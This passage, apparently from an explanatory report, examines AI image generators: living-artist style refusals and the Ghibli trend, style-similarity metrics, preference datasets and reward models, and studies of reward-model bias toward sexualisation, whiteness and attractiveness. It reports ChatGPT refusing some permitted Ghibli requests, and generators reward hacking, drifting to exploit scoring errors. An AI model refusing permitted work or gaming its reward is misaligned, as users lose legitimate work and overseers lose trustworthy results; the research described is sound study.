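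The London judgment is therefore poor evidence that British law permits training on other people's pictures. The judge had the order state that Getty had abandoned the other claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. Getty's American case is broader, and in April 2026 a federal judge in California let most of it proceed, including the claim that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models (Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026)).

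### The living-artist rule and Studio Ghibli

Developers have gone further than the law requires. OpenAI first refused requests for the style of a living artist in October 2023, with DALL·E 3, and kept a list of blocked names. It also included a refusal when it launched ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025. OpenAI said it was taking this conservative approach because of concerns in the creative community, while it learned how artists used the tool.

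ChatGPT's new image generator could mimic the styles of studios such as Pixar and Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*, but restricted the styles of individual living artists, TechCrunch reported. Within days, users were uploading family photos and asking ChatGPT to redraw them as Ghibli scenes. Sam Altman used a Ghibli-style image as his profile picture.

eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* took the living-artist refusal as the end of the fun. The headline goes too far. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI still allowed studio styles, so that fans could make creative work. ChatGPT did sometimes refuse Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, but this seems to have been contrary to OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does not mention artist styles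 at all, so a working illustrator can't learn from it whether the refusal still applies.

There is a case for treating a studio differently from an individual artist. A studio's style is the work of many people, some of whom left long ago, and a company can survive a wave of imitation that might ruin one person. A generated cartoon of a family on holiday doesn't replace a Ghibli film, but a generated portrait does compete with the work of an illustrator who draws portraits for a living.

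But Ghibli is an awkward example for OpenAI's rule, because many people think of the studio's look as the style of its co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive when the wave began. If a generator should refuse a request for Miyazaki's style, it is hard to see why it should produce the same picture when the user names his studio instead. Size doesn't reliably distinguish a studio from an individual artist either, since an illustrator may trade as a studio of one and a famous painter may employ dozens of assistants.

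The rule's limit to living artists doesn't follow copyright. Picasso died in 1973, so his pictures remain in copyright in much of Europe until the end of 2043, but the rule lets anyone imitate his style. This is defensible if the aim is to protect people who still need commissions, though it does less for a widow who lives on income from licensing her husband's work.

The blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* offers a less flattering explanation. It reports that ChatGPT refused anything that hinted at *Star Wars* and suggests, without evidence of OpenAI's motives, that OpenAI would rather face smaller companies in court than Disney or Nintendo. But *Star Wars* requests also tend to involve characters, which copyright does protect, so a cautious lawyer might have drawn the same line regardless of who could afford to sue.

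It would be better to test whether the imitation replaces something the artist sells than whether the artist is a person or a company. Under that test, a generator would produce most family portraits in the Ghibli style but refuse to produce a set of backgrounds for a rival animated film. However, a generator usually has no information about what the requester will do with a picture. Refusing requests that name living artists is a rough substitute that a developer can apply. To be consistent, the developer would also have to refuse requests that name a studio when most people would take the name to mean one living artist.

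### Measuring a resemblance

A rule about names catches only the requests that use them. To find out whether a picture imitates an artist, a developer or a court needs some way to compare styles. Somepalli and colleagues proposed one in 2024, in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They trained an image encoder, a network that turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), here scaled to have length 1. Their training pictures carried tags for artists, movements and other marks of style, and the encoder learned to place pictures with the same tag close together. Training of this kind reduces a quantity which, in its simplest form, is

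L = −log [ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(f(x) · f(x′) / τ) ]

Here x⁺ is a picture that shares a tag with x, the sum runs over all pictures x′ that the encoder compares with x, and τ controls how heavily training penalises placing x close to pictures that share no tag with it. The product f(x) · f(x⁺) reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists of numbers are identical. L is therefore small when x is much closer to x⁺ than to the other pictures.

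To score a generated picture g, the researcher averages the encoder's results for an artist's known works, scales the average to length 1 and calls it p_A. The similarity is then

s(g, A) = f(g) · p_A

A higher score means a closer resemblance, but it has to be compared with other scores, because 0.7 could be unusually high for an artist with an eccentric style and ordinary for one with a common style. Pictures by human followers of the same artist would make a good baseline. If the generated portrait scores no higher than theirs, it resembles the artist's work no more than pictures that people have always been free to paint.

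The score misses several things that matter to the illustrator. If an artist has worked in two very different styles, an average may represent neither well. An encoder may also learn subject matter along with style, so a picture of boats may score as similar to the work of a painter known for harbours even if the style is different. Most importantly, resemblance doesn't show where a style came from. A picture may score highly because the model trained on the illustrator's work or on that of the illustrator's teacher. The score also can't help judge the use of the illustrator's name or show whether a buyer would accept the imitation in place of the original.

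In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements*, Moayeri and colleagues first asked whether an artist has a recognisable style at all. They tested whether software could identify 372 artists from sets of their works instead of single pictures. When they gave it sets of generated pictures, simple prompts appeared to copy the styles of only about 20% of the artists. That figure may not hold for illustrators working now, because the collection came from WikiArt, which leans towards historically famous artists. The software also described styles as combinations of named elements, which a judge or juror could check by eye.

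### Is a machine just another student?

The usual defence of imitation is that every artist learns by it. OpenAI and Microsoft make a similar argument about text in their New York litigation, saying that models "learn" from works instead of reproducing them. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the publishers suing them answer that unlicensed copying has produced products that compete with their own.

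The defence that a generator learns by imitation, as a student does, is a good answer to the claim that imitation is wrong in itself. Few illustrators would want a rule against working in a style somebody else had invented. But the defence assumes that the freedom people give a student should extend to any learner, however different the consequences. People tolerated imitation under conditions that kept its effects small, since a student takes years to master a style, usually drifts away from it, and can draw only so many pictures in a week. A generator can supply the style to millions of people on the day it launches and continue indefinitely.

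One problem with the argument from scale is that artists can lose just as much work when nobody imitates their style. Photography took work from portrait painters without copying their brushwork, and a publisher who replaces an illustrator with a generic AI picture costs the illustrator as much money as one who asks for their style by name. If the complaint were only about lost work, it would be a complaint about automation, and refusing to imitate styles would do little to address it. Style imitation differs because the artist's own pictures helped to make the substitute. Many people find that unfair even when the artist loses little money. Others reply that a teacher who trains a future rival has no claim on the rival's earnings, although the teacher, unlike the artist, chose to help.

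An illustrator has a stronger claim when the request uses their name. In 2022 Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that a site collecting Stable Diffusion prompts showed about 93,000 uses of the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, compared with around 2,000 or fewer for Picasso. Rutkowski worried that people looking for his work would find other people's generated pictures instead. Freelance artists get hired through the names they have built, so filling the search results with imitations makes those names less useful for finding work, even if no buyer mistakes an imitation for the real thing. The requester also loses little by leaving out the name, since they can still ask for loose ink lines and muted colours, as they would when briefing a human illustrator who worked in a similar manner.

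Kirkpatrick's comparison of a synthetic performance to a forged cheque also applies here to some extent. A picture that carries the illustrator's signature, or that its maker passes off as the illustrator's work, relies on an authority that only the illustrator can give. An unsigned portrait in the same style doesn't, so the requester who hangs it in the office hasn't committed forgery.

### What has happened to artists' work

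There is fairly good evidence that image generators have reduced demand for some kinds of commissioned work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared job advertisements on a large freelancing platform before and after the tools appeared. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% relative to those for work that AI was less able to do. The data end in 2023, before the Ghibli wave and before generators could reliably follow long instructions, so they are of little use for estimating the effect now. They also measure advertisements, not income. An artist who gets fewer enquiries may keep the best-paid ones, or may lose the small jobs that used to fill the gaps between large ones.

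In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-made pictures. Buyers gained from a larger choice, while the new pictures crowded out work made without AI. That hurts many artists, but it also benefits people who needed a picture and could now find or afford one.

Neither study separates illustrators who lost work to imitations of their own style from those who lost it to generic images. The first group could be much smaller, since requests to imitate a named artist were rare in Google's data. A better test would compare the commissions of artists whose names a generator accepts in prompts with those of similar artists whose names it blocks. Someone with access to OpenAI's blocklist could have made this comparison.

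### Credit, payment and permission

The easiest compromise is to credit the artist by naming them beside the picture and linking to their website. The Andersen case shows the risk, because one of the complaints against Midjourney is that it published artists' names in a way that suggested endorsement. A credit that the artist never agreed to may also help sell the imitation. Credit works better when the artist has agreed to it and it makes clear that they did not draw the picture.

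Paying artists for imitation requires deciding whom to pay. Dividing the money by similarity score would reward artists whose work resembles the output, whether or not the model had learned from them. Paying an artist whenever a user types their name is simpler and easier to audit, but it might not earn them much. At five cents a request, the 93,000 prompts that used Rutkowski's name would have earned him $4,650, which is less than a few substantial commissions might bring. The fee would also favour artists famous enough for users to name, and pay nothing to the thousands of others whose pictures the model learned basic skills from, such as drawing hands.

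Under opt-in licensing, the generator would imitate only artists who had agreed to it, on terms they had accepted. This suits a profession divided about AI, because each artist can decide. It is also easier to run than opt-in for faces, because the service needs only a list of names, not biometric records. An artist could allow birthday cards but forbid advertising, and could withdraw later. The service would then stop accepting prompts that use the artist's name, but the model would retain what it had already learned from the pictures.

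A developer may have little reason to pay for something the law lets it take. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief in the OpenAI litigation that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist, and that courts should count damage to them as harm. The group has an interest in that conclusion, and a market in which large archives sell access to millions of files may offer little to one illustrator. But if courts decide that training on pictures requires permission, developers will have to bargain for the works, and artists could insist on limits to imitating their style. If not, an illustrator's protection against imitation will depend mostly on rules that companies adopt voluntarily and can drop without notice.

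## How is a generator trained to please the person who asks?

Company rules about faces and styles apply to a generator that has usually already gone through preference tuning. Preference tuning uses people's choices between images to correct faults such as extra fingers and missing objects, so it matters who chose and what instructions they had.

### Who compares the images

Much of the published research draws on a few large collections of people's choices between images. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses choices from the chat history of a Discord channel where people made pictures with Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, received several images and sent one back for refinement, and the researchers counted that image as preferred. Their dataset and the reward model they built from it are called HPS, short for Human Preference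 Score.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app for *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) and advertised it on social media. Users wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Kirstain and colleagues prefer these users to paid raters because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they hoped to get.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through a data annotation company and gave them prompts that real users had typed. The raters scored each image from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies or sexual content, and then ranked all the images for each prompt.

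*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) also used paid raters, and told them to judge "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Raters were to choose an attractive image over a blurred or distorted one even if the worse image fitted the prompt better. When two images had similar appeal, they were to choose the one that fitted the prompt better. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 raters judge each pair, and admitted only raters who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. It also included choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

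| Dataset | Who chose | Basis for choosing | Number of choices or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | Their own purposes, without instructions | 25,205 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of the web app | Which image they preferred for their own prompt | 968,965 |
| ImageReward | Raters from an annotation company | Match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | 136,892 |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Image quality and match to the prompt | 798,090 |
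| HPS v3 | Screened raters and Midjourney users | Raters: aesthetics, match to the prompt, coherence | 1.17 million |

The web-app and Discord users judged pictures they had requested themselves, and the paid raters stood in for requesters. Nobody in the five groups was assigned to represent the people in the pictures.

### Turning choices into a score

A reward model takes a prompt c and an image x and returns a number, r(c, x). Researchers fit it so that the difference between two images' scores predicts which one people will choose:

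P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If image A scores 2.5 and image B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the model means reducing the average of this loss over all the recorded pairs:

L = −log σ( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) )

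Here x_w is the image the person chose (the winner) and x_l is the one they rejected (the loser). The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if the loser does, and the larger loss makes training change the network more strongly to correct the error. A ranking provides many pairs, so ranking nine images without ties gives 36 pairs. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 50% for each image. Ma and colleagues have their model estimate how uncertain each score is, because raters often disagree.

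On test prompts, Kirstain and colleagues' reward model, PickScore, predicted users' preferences with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and knew only the prompt, not what else the user had wanted. The result shows that requesters' tastes are partly predictable, and that outsiders guess them poorly.

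Comparisons also don't record whether either image is acceptable. Adding 100 points to the score of every image for a prompt would change none of the predictions, so a score of zero doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable images. Someone who thinks that neither of two pictures of a colleague should exist can at most declare a tie, and the model then learns only that the two are equally good.

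### Training the generator on the score

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the generator itself. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early example, treated each step of noise removal as a decision and gave the reward only at the end, when the image was complete. With the notation used earlier for diffusion, the objective, which *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives in much the same form, is to maximise

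E[ r(c, z_0) − β · Σ_t KL( p_θ(z_(t−1) | z_t, c) ‖ p_ref(z_(t−1) | z_t, c) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- E is the average over prompts and over the images the generator makes for them.
- z_0 is the finished image, and z_t is the noisy image at step t.
- θ stands for the generator's weights, which training changes.
- p_θ gives the probabilities of each possible next, slightly cleaner image under the generator in training. p_ref gives the same probabilities under the original generator.
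- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second. It is zero when they are identical.
- β sets how heavily the objective penalises that drift.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. A generator that maximises the score alone can drift towards images that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a failure called reward hacking. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports what happened when the penalty was removed. When the reward was for composing a scene correctly, the generator still scored 0.95 on that task, but its images were significantly worse on separate measures of quality and preference. When the reward was PickScore, the images became less varied.

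Flow-GRPO applies a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to image generators. It makes a group of images for the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) writes as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four images score 4, 3, 3 and 2. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes images like the first more likely and images like the last less likely.

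Methods of this family are the main current form of reinforcement learning for images. According to *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026), Flow-GRPO and the similar DanceGRPO made this training a general stage in building image generators, and it has since spread to editing. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a faster alternative to Flow-GRPO and uses HPSv3 as the reward. The tuned generator also improved on five other measures, so it had learned more than the quirks of HPSv3, although at least one of the five, ImageReward, is also based on people's choices between images.

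According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba tuned its commercial generator Qwen-Image-2.0 with GRPO and several reward models. For new images, these score prompt match, aesthetics and portrait fidelity. For edits, they score whether the result follows the instruction and keeps the face recognisable as the same person. As with Grok Imagine, preserving faces better also makes fakes of other people more recognisable.

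Xu and colleagues used a more direct method. They traced the score back through one of the last steps of noise removal to find which weight changes would raise it. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) describes this approach as prone to severe reward hacking.

### Learning from the pairs directly

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the generator has to make fresh images for every update. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook account, adds that it can be unstable and requires running several large models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the separate reward model and trains the generator on the recorded pairs. In the version for diffusion models, Diffusion-DPO, the loss for one pair is

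L = −log σ( −β · [d(x_w) − d(x_l)] )

d(x) = ½‖ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε‖² − ½‖ε_ref(z_t, c) − ε‖²

The chosen and rejected images are x_w and x_l. The software adds random noise ε to an image x to make z_t. The generator being tuned estimates that noise as ε_θ, and a frozen copy of the original generator estimates it as ε_ref. The double bars measure the size of each error. The quantity d(x) is negative when the tuned generator estimates the noise more accurately than the original. β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap between d(x_w) and d(x_l). The loss falls when the tuned generator improves on the chosen image relative to the rejected one.

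The loss rewards only the gap between the generator's error on the losing image and its error on the winning one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training can widen this gap while making the generator worse at restoring both images, as long as it gets worse faster at the loser. The paper's correction reduces the loser's influence whenever that influence would increase the error on the winner.

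DPO also trains on a fixed set of images, which limits what the generator can learn. But it is still used. *FestDPO* (2026) adapts it to generators that finish an image in a few steps, and uses an updated Pick-a-Pic collection of 851,293 pairs.

### Choosing among images and ranking generators

A reward model can improve what the requester gets without changing the generator. The simplest way is to make many images and deliver the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompts. Human judges preferred the image scored highest by their reward model, PickScore, to an ordinary single image 71.4% of the time. With 64 images per prompt, Xu and colleagues' reward model achieved a similar 73.3%.

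Another way to raise the score is to adjust the starting noise. The program generates an image, calculates how a small change in the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to study reward models and found that it sexualized women more than men. They also note that developers use reward models to filter training images, so these models can influence a generator before preference tuning begins.

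Researchers also use reward models to rank generators. The HPS v2 benchmark averages a generator's scores over 3,200 prompts in four styles. Public leaderboards called arenas use people's votes instead. Visitors compare two generators' images for the same prompt, and their votes determine each generator's Elo rating, as in chess. Alibaba reports that preference tuning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's rating by 78 points for new images and 93 for edits. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned version should beat the untuned one in about 61% of comparisons for new images and 63% for edits.

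Arena votes also come from the people requesting images. If a requester asked for a stranger's face in a humiliating scene, a generator that declined would presumably lose to one that complied, and the stranger would have no vote.

### What a harmlessness rating can add

Of the five datasets, only ImageReward includes harm as a criterion in its instructions to raters. Xu and colleagues told their raters that images should not cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", damage property or the environment, or harm institutions that people depend on. "People" could include a person in the picture, but the examples are images that are pornographic, violent, prejudiced or uncomfortable to see, all of which a rater can recognise by looking.

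Under one rule, if two images match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm "the users", whom the instructions describe as the people most affected by the task in the real world. In the fake arrest case, however, the person most affected is the colleague, not the user who typed the request.

The instructions also allow nudity when a prompt calls for art, but treat it as a violation "in the case of real people". This could mean identifiable individuals or any realistic body. Under either reading, if one of the results for the swimwear request goes further and shows the colleague nude, the rater should rank it lower, which helps the colleague. Raters apply this rule without any information about consent, so they would also mark down a nude portrait that the sitter wanted.

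Harm is one of several criteria for ranking the images. Fidelity and harmlessness usually count for more than matching the prompt, but an image that matches the prompt much better can rank higher if it is only slightly more harmful and avoids sensitive content. Lamba and colleagues distinguish methods that treat safety as an explicit constraint from those that treat it as one more preference. A score fitted to these rankings treats safety as a preference.

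A harmlessness rating also can't reflect facts that the rater doesn't have. A realistic picture of an unknown man in handcuffs may look well composed to a rater, who can't tell whether the man is real or whether the arrest took place. The raters could tick a box if a prompt contained information identifying someone, but the instructions for ranking the images don't mention that box.

The datasets contain few of the cases where such facts would matter most. The first HPS dataset left out every image that users had made from another image, because uploaded pictures might be private, so the reward model never learned from edits of a stranger's photo. For HPS v2, ChatGPT rewrote the prompts to remove artists' names and other style words, partly because such words would be unfair to generators that hadn't trained on those artists. About 15% of the prompts in the source collection named Greg Rutkowski.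 In one published example, the rewriting removed both Rutkowski's name and that of the actor Robert Redford, so a rater would not have known that the user had asked for either man.

Xu and colleagues kept artists' names in the prompts and advised raters to look up any style they didn't recognise. Since a good image had to match its prompt, a closer imitation of a named illustrator would presumably earn a higher rank. On this point the instructions favour the requester over the artist.

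### Why the score cannot represent consent

Suppose an employee uploads their own staff photo and asks for a picture of themselves in swimwear for a holiday invitation. A co-worker then uploads the same photo with the same prompt, without the employee's consent, and the generator produces an identical image. A reward model scores the image against the prompt, and a reward model for edits may also use the uploaded photo. All of these inputs are the same in both cases, so the model must give both images the same score, whatever choices it learned from.

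A better reward model still could not determine whether the person depicted consented. More data and a larger network can make its score reflect the inputs more accurately, but consent depends on what happened between two people, and the inputs don't record that. A model that recognises a famous actor still has no record of whether she agreed. Diffusion-DPO has the same limitation, even though it has no separate reward model, because each training example consists of a prompt and two images.

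Even if the score doesn't represent consent, a developer could train it to penalize content that people usually haven't consented to. Most sexualized edits of strangers' photos are probably unwelcome, so a low score for all of them would be right more often than not. This is a sensible default for sexual content, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned similarly about a service that can't check consent. But because the rule is based on content, the generator would refuse the colleague's own request along with the co-worker's, and the rule wouldn't prevent an ordinary-looking portrait that the person shown never wanted.

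Another suggestion is to have the people in the pictures rate them. Their ratings would probably teach a generator to draw kinder caricatures, which would be worthwhile, but they would still measure whether people like a picture, not whether they agreed to it. On Kirkpatrick's view, a flattering portrait can still use someone's face without authority.

The prompt also cannot reliably show whether the colleague agreed. A requester can say that the colleague agreed whether or not it is true, and a reward that raised the score for such statements would only train the generator to comply with them.

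Adding another input is technically easy. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a generator a profile of the user alongside the prompt, which added about 6% to the time per image. They simulated 1,000 users and had a language model infer what each would tolerate from attributes such as age, religion and health. The same image could then be preferred for one user and rejected for another. This suits a person who would rather not see violence. But the method also leaves harassment and sexuality to the user's tolerance, which should not decide whether the generator makes a harassing or sexual picture of a colleague.

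Other work on personal tastes also focuses on the requester. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits rewards to individual people, using the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices. Equivalent information about a third party would have to come from outside the preference data, such as from a record of who has agreed to appear or a check that the face in the photo belongs to the account holder.

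Even with that information, a developer could not simply subtract points when permission is missing. In the GRPO example, taking 10 points from all four images gives scores of −6, −7, −7 and −8, which leaves the advantages unchanged. *CANDOR* (2026) makes the general point that, under this method, a reward affects training only through the relative scores it gives to images for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO's software divides by the spread of scores across a larger batch, so the deduction could change the size of the updates there, but not which images they favour.

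The deduction has to apply only to certain images, such as those in which the person is recognisable. The generator also needs to receive information about permission. Otherwise it has no basis for treating the colleague's request differently from the co-worker's, and training can only make it more or less cautious with both. A check before generation avoids this problem because it can stop the co-worker's request and allow the colleague's without changing the generator.

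## Do preference rewards work against the people shown?

A reward model has no information about whether the person in a picture agreed to appear, but its score depends on how that person looks. If the score rises when a woman wears less, or when a face becomes younger or paler, a generator tuned on it will drift that way even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Three recent studies found such effects in several of the most widely used reward models, though mostly in pictures of people who don't exist.

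### What optimisation does to clothing

Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise, as described earlier, and left the generators' weights alone. Each step of their procedure computes

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here ε is the starting noise, p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the picture the generator makes from them, and R is the picture's score. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the noise that would raise the total in brackets fastest, and η sets the size of the step. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator expects, and λ sets how much R counts. After 100 steps, the researchers compared the final picture with the initial one.

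The researchers used three small generators that make a picture in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or a woman, sometimes of a stated ethnicity, doing something ordinary such as eating pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant. A classifier then rated how unsuitable for work each picture was, as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted every picture not rated neutral.

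With PickScore as the reward, the share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but its formula subtracts the rate before optimisation from the rate after it. Bare skin, as a share of the visible person, grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the scores tested, and with PixArt-α it raised the flagged share by 25 points. Some of the published sequences show clothes disappearing and poses becoming sexual as the score rises. But pictures rated "low" also count as flagged, so the 19 points include mild pictures as well as nudes.

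The generator could cause some of this. Its training images may contain many sexualized women, so almost any disturbance of the noise might produce such images. To control for that, the team ran the same procedure with a score that uses no training data and measures only the amount of fine detail in a picture. Any rise in flagged pictures under that score would come from the generator or the procedure, not from people's preferences.

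The paper describes this neutral baseline inconsistently. In the main text, the score rewards fine detail, but in the supplement's formula it rewards smoothness. Bare skin is smoother than most clothing, so if the supplement is right, the baseline might itself favour skin and make the effect of preferences look smaller than it is.

PickScore may stand out partly because of the data behind it. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) notes that version 2 of PickScore's dataset, Pick-a-Pic, contains not-safe-for-work prompts. ImageReward's raters were told to mark down sexual content, but ImageReward still produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo.

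Optimising the noise is also a harsh test, because it applies the score to every picture 100 times. Ordinary preference tuning seems to have a much smaller effect. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports the results of tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. On that dataset's prompts, a classifier flagged 4.4% of the original generator's pictures, 5.4% after the paper's own tuning method and 5.8% after Diffusion-DPO. These figures don't separate women from men, so the average could hide a larger rise for women. The classifier and prompts also differ from those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Even so, a rise of about one point is much smaller than a rise of 19.

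### Changes of apparent race

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that mentioned no race or gender, such as a photo of a doctor at work. Generators tend to draw the same few kinds of people for such prompts, so the team searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman, and then optimised that noise as before. They did this for four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. They classified each picture by comparing it with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

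ImageReward and HPS turned more than 80% of the pictures of Black subjects into pictures that the software classified as White. Across all non-White groups, the average share that changed to White was 76% for ImageReward and 89% for HPS. Pictures that started as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

The team ran the same test with CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, with no preference tuning. It turned 36% of the non-White subjects White. HPS is CLIP further trained on people's choices, so part of its effect probably comes from the original CLIP model.

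When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, the non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White. This counts against the explanation that noise found by a special search might be so fragile that any change to it returns the generator to its usual White doctor. The race classifications are less certain, because CLIP also made those, and human judges might have seen fewer changes of race.

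The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". This supports the race result because the test involved no optimisation.

These findings may not carry over to photos of real people, where a bias measured on generated faces may be smaller or even reversed. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photos of faces and 54 generated pictures, changing nothing else. An older scorer, LAION-Aesthetics, clearly favoured darker skin in the generated pictures, but in the real photos the effect reversed and was only about a sixth as large. Both LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore scored real faces highest at or near their original skin tone, and lower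 when the skin was changed in either direction. Changing skin lightness does not change a person's apparent race, however, and Xu does not claim to refute Abdel Magid and colleagues.

### Better-looking faces count as better pictures

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) begins with an experiment on human raters, in which 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants were told that every face was AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

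The most informative comparison is between the two real photographs in each set, since neither has the faults of a generated picture. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image, whether they were asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Asking about quality therefore seems to reduce the bias without removing it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

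The team then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They entered the less attractive real photos (average rating 34) against the more attractive generated faces (average 68) and ran 10,000 simulated contests. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead. On the usual scale, that lead corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−124/400)) ≈ 67%

When the team instead compared more attractive real photos with less attractive generated ones, the real photos won 52% of the time, a lead of about 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much narrower here (64 against 54), so one would expect a smaller lead.

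Mannering and colleagues describe these as constructed cases and do not claim to have measured the distortion in any existing leaderboard. Public arenas also include requests for logos and landscapes, which would weaken the effect. But a company could still raise its ranking by making everyone in its pictures better looking.

Reward models trained on such comparisons show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces, strengthening or weakening one attribute at a time, and measured how closely each model's score followed the edits. Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Making a face "chubby" lowered the score from three of those four. For the fifth, ImageReward, "attractive" ranked fourth, at 0.30.

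Editing software can change more than the attribute it targets, so the team also tested HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. The score's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35 in both, which means attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the score (0.35 squared). That is enough to affect training, though most of the variation comes from other things.

Generators tuned on these scores drifted as expected. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. Over three rounds of training, an automatic rater scored the faces as more attractive, and the faces also became younger and more often female.

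In a separate test, the researchers asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise with HPSv2.1 for 20 steps. The average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, even though the pictures now contradicted the prompt. The test shows that optimising for the score can override a request, but it left the generator's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that a tuned product will do the same.

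### From people's choices to the tuned generator

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender bias from the preference data through the reward models to the tuned generator. It studies video generators because developers commonly tune them with reward models built for still images.

The team looked at pairs in the preference data where one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In the HPS v2 dataset, people favoured the picture of the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the picture of the woman for 11 of 18 activities, a split that chance alone would produce fairly often.

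Next, the team had reward models score generated pictures of men and women doing the same things. Finally, they tuned one video generator separately with each reward model and counted the people in its videos. The prompts stated the person's ethnicity but not gender. In the table, lean is measured in standard deviations, and a positive lean means the reward model scored men higher. The shares of men are calculated from the study's index of gender balance.

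| Reward model used for tuning | Lean towards men | Men among the people shown |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built by the team to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built by the team to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

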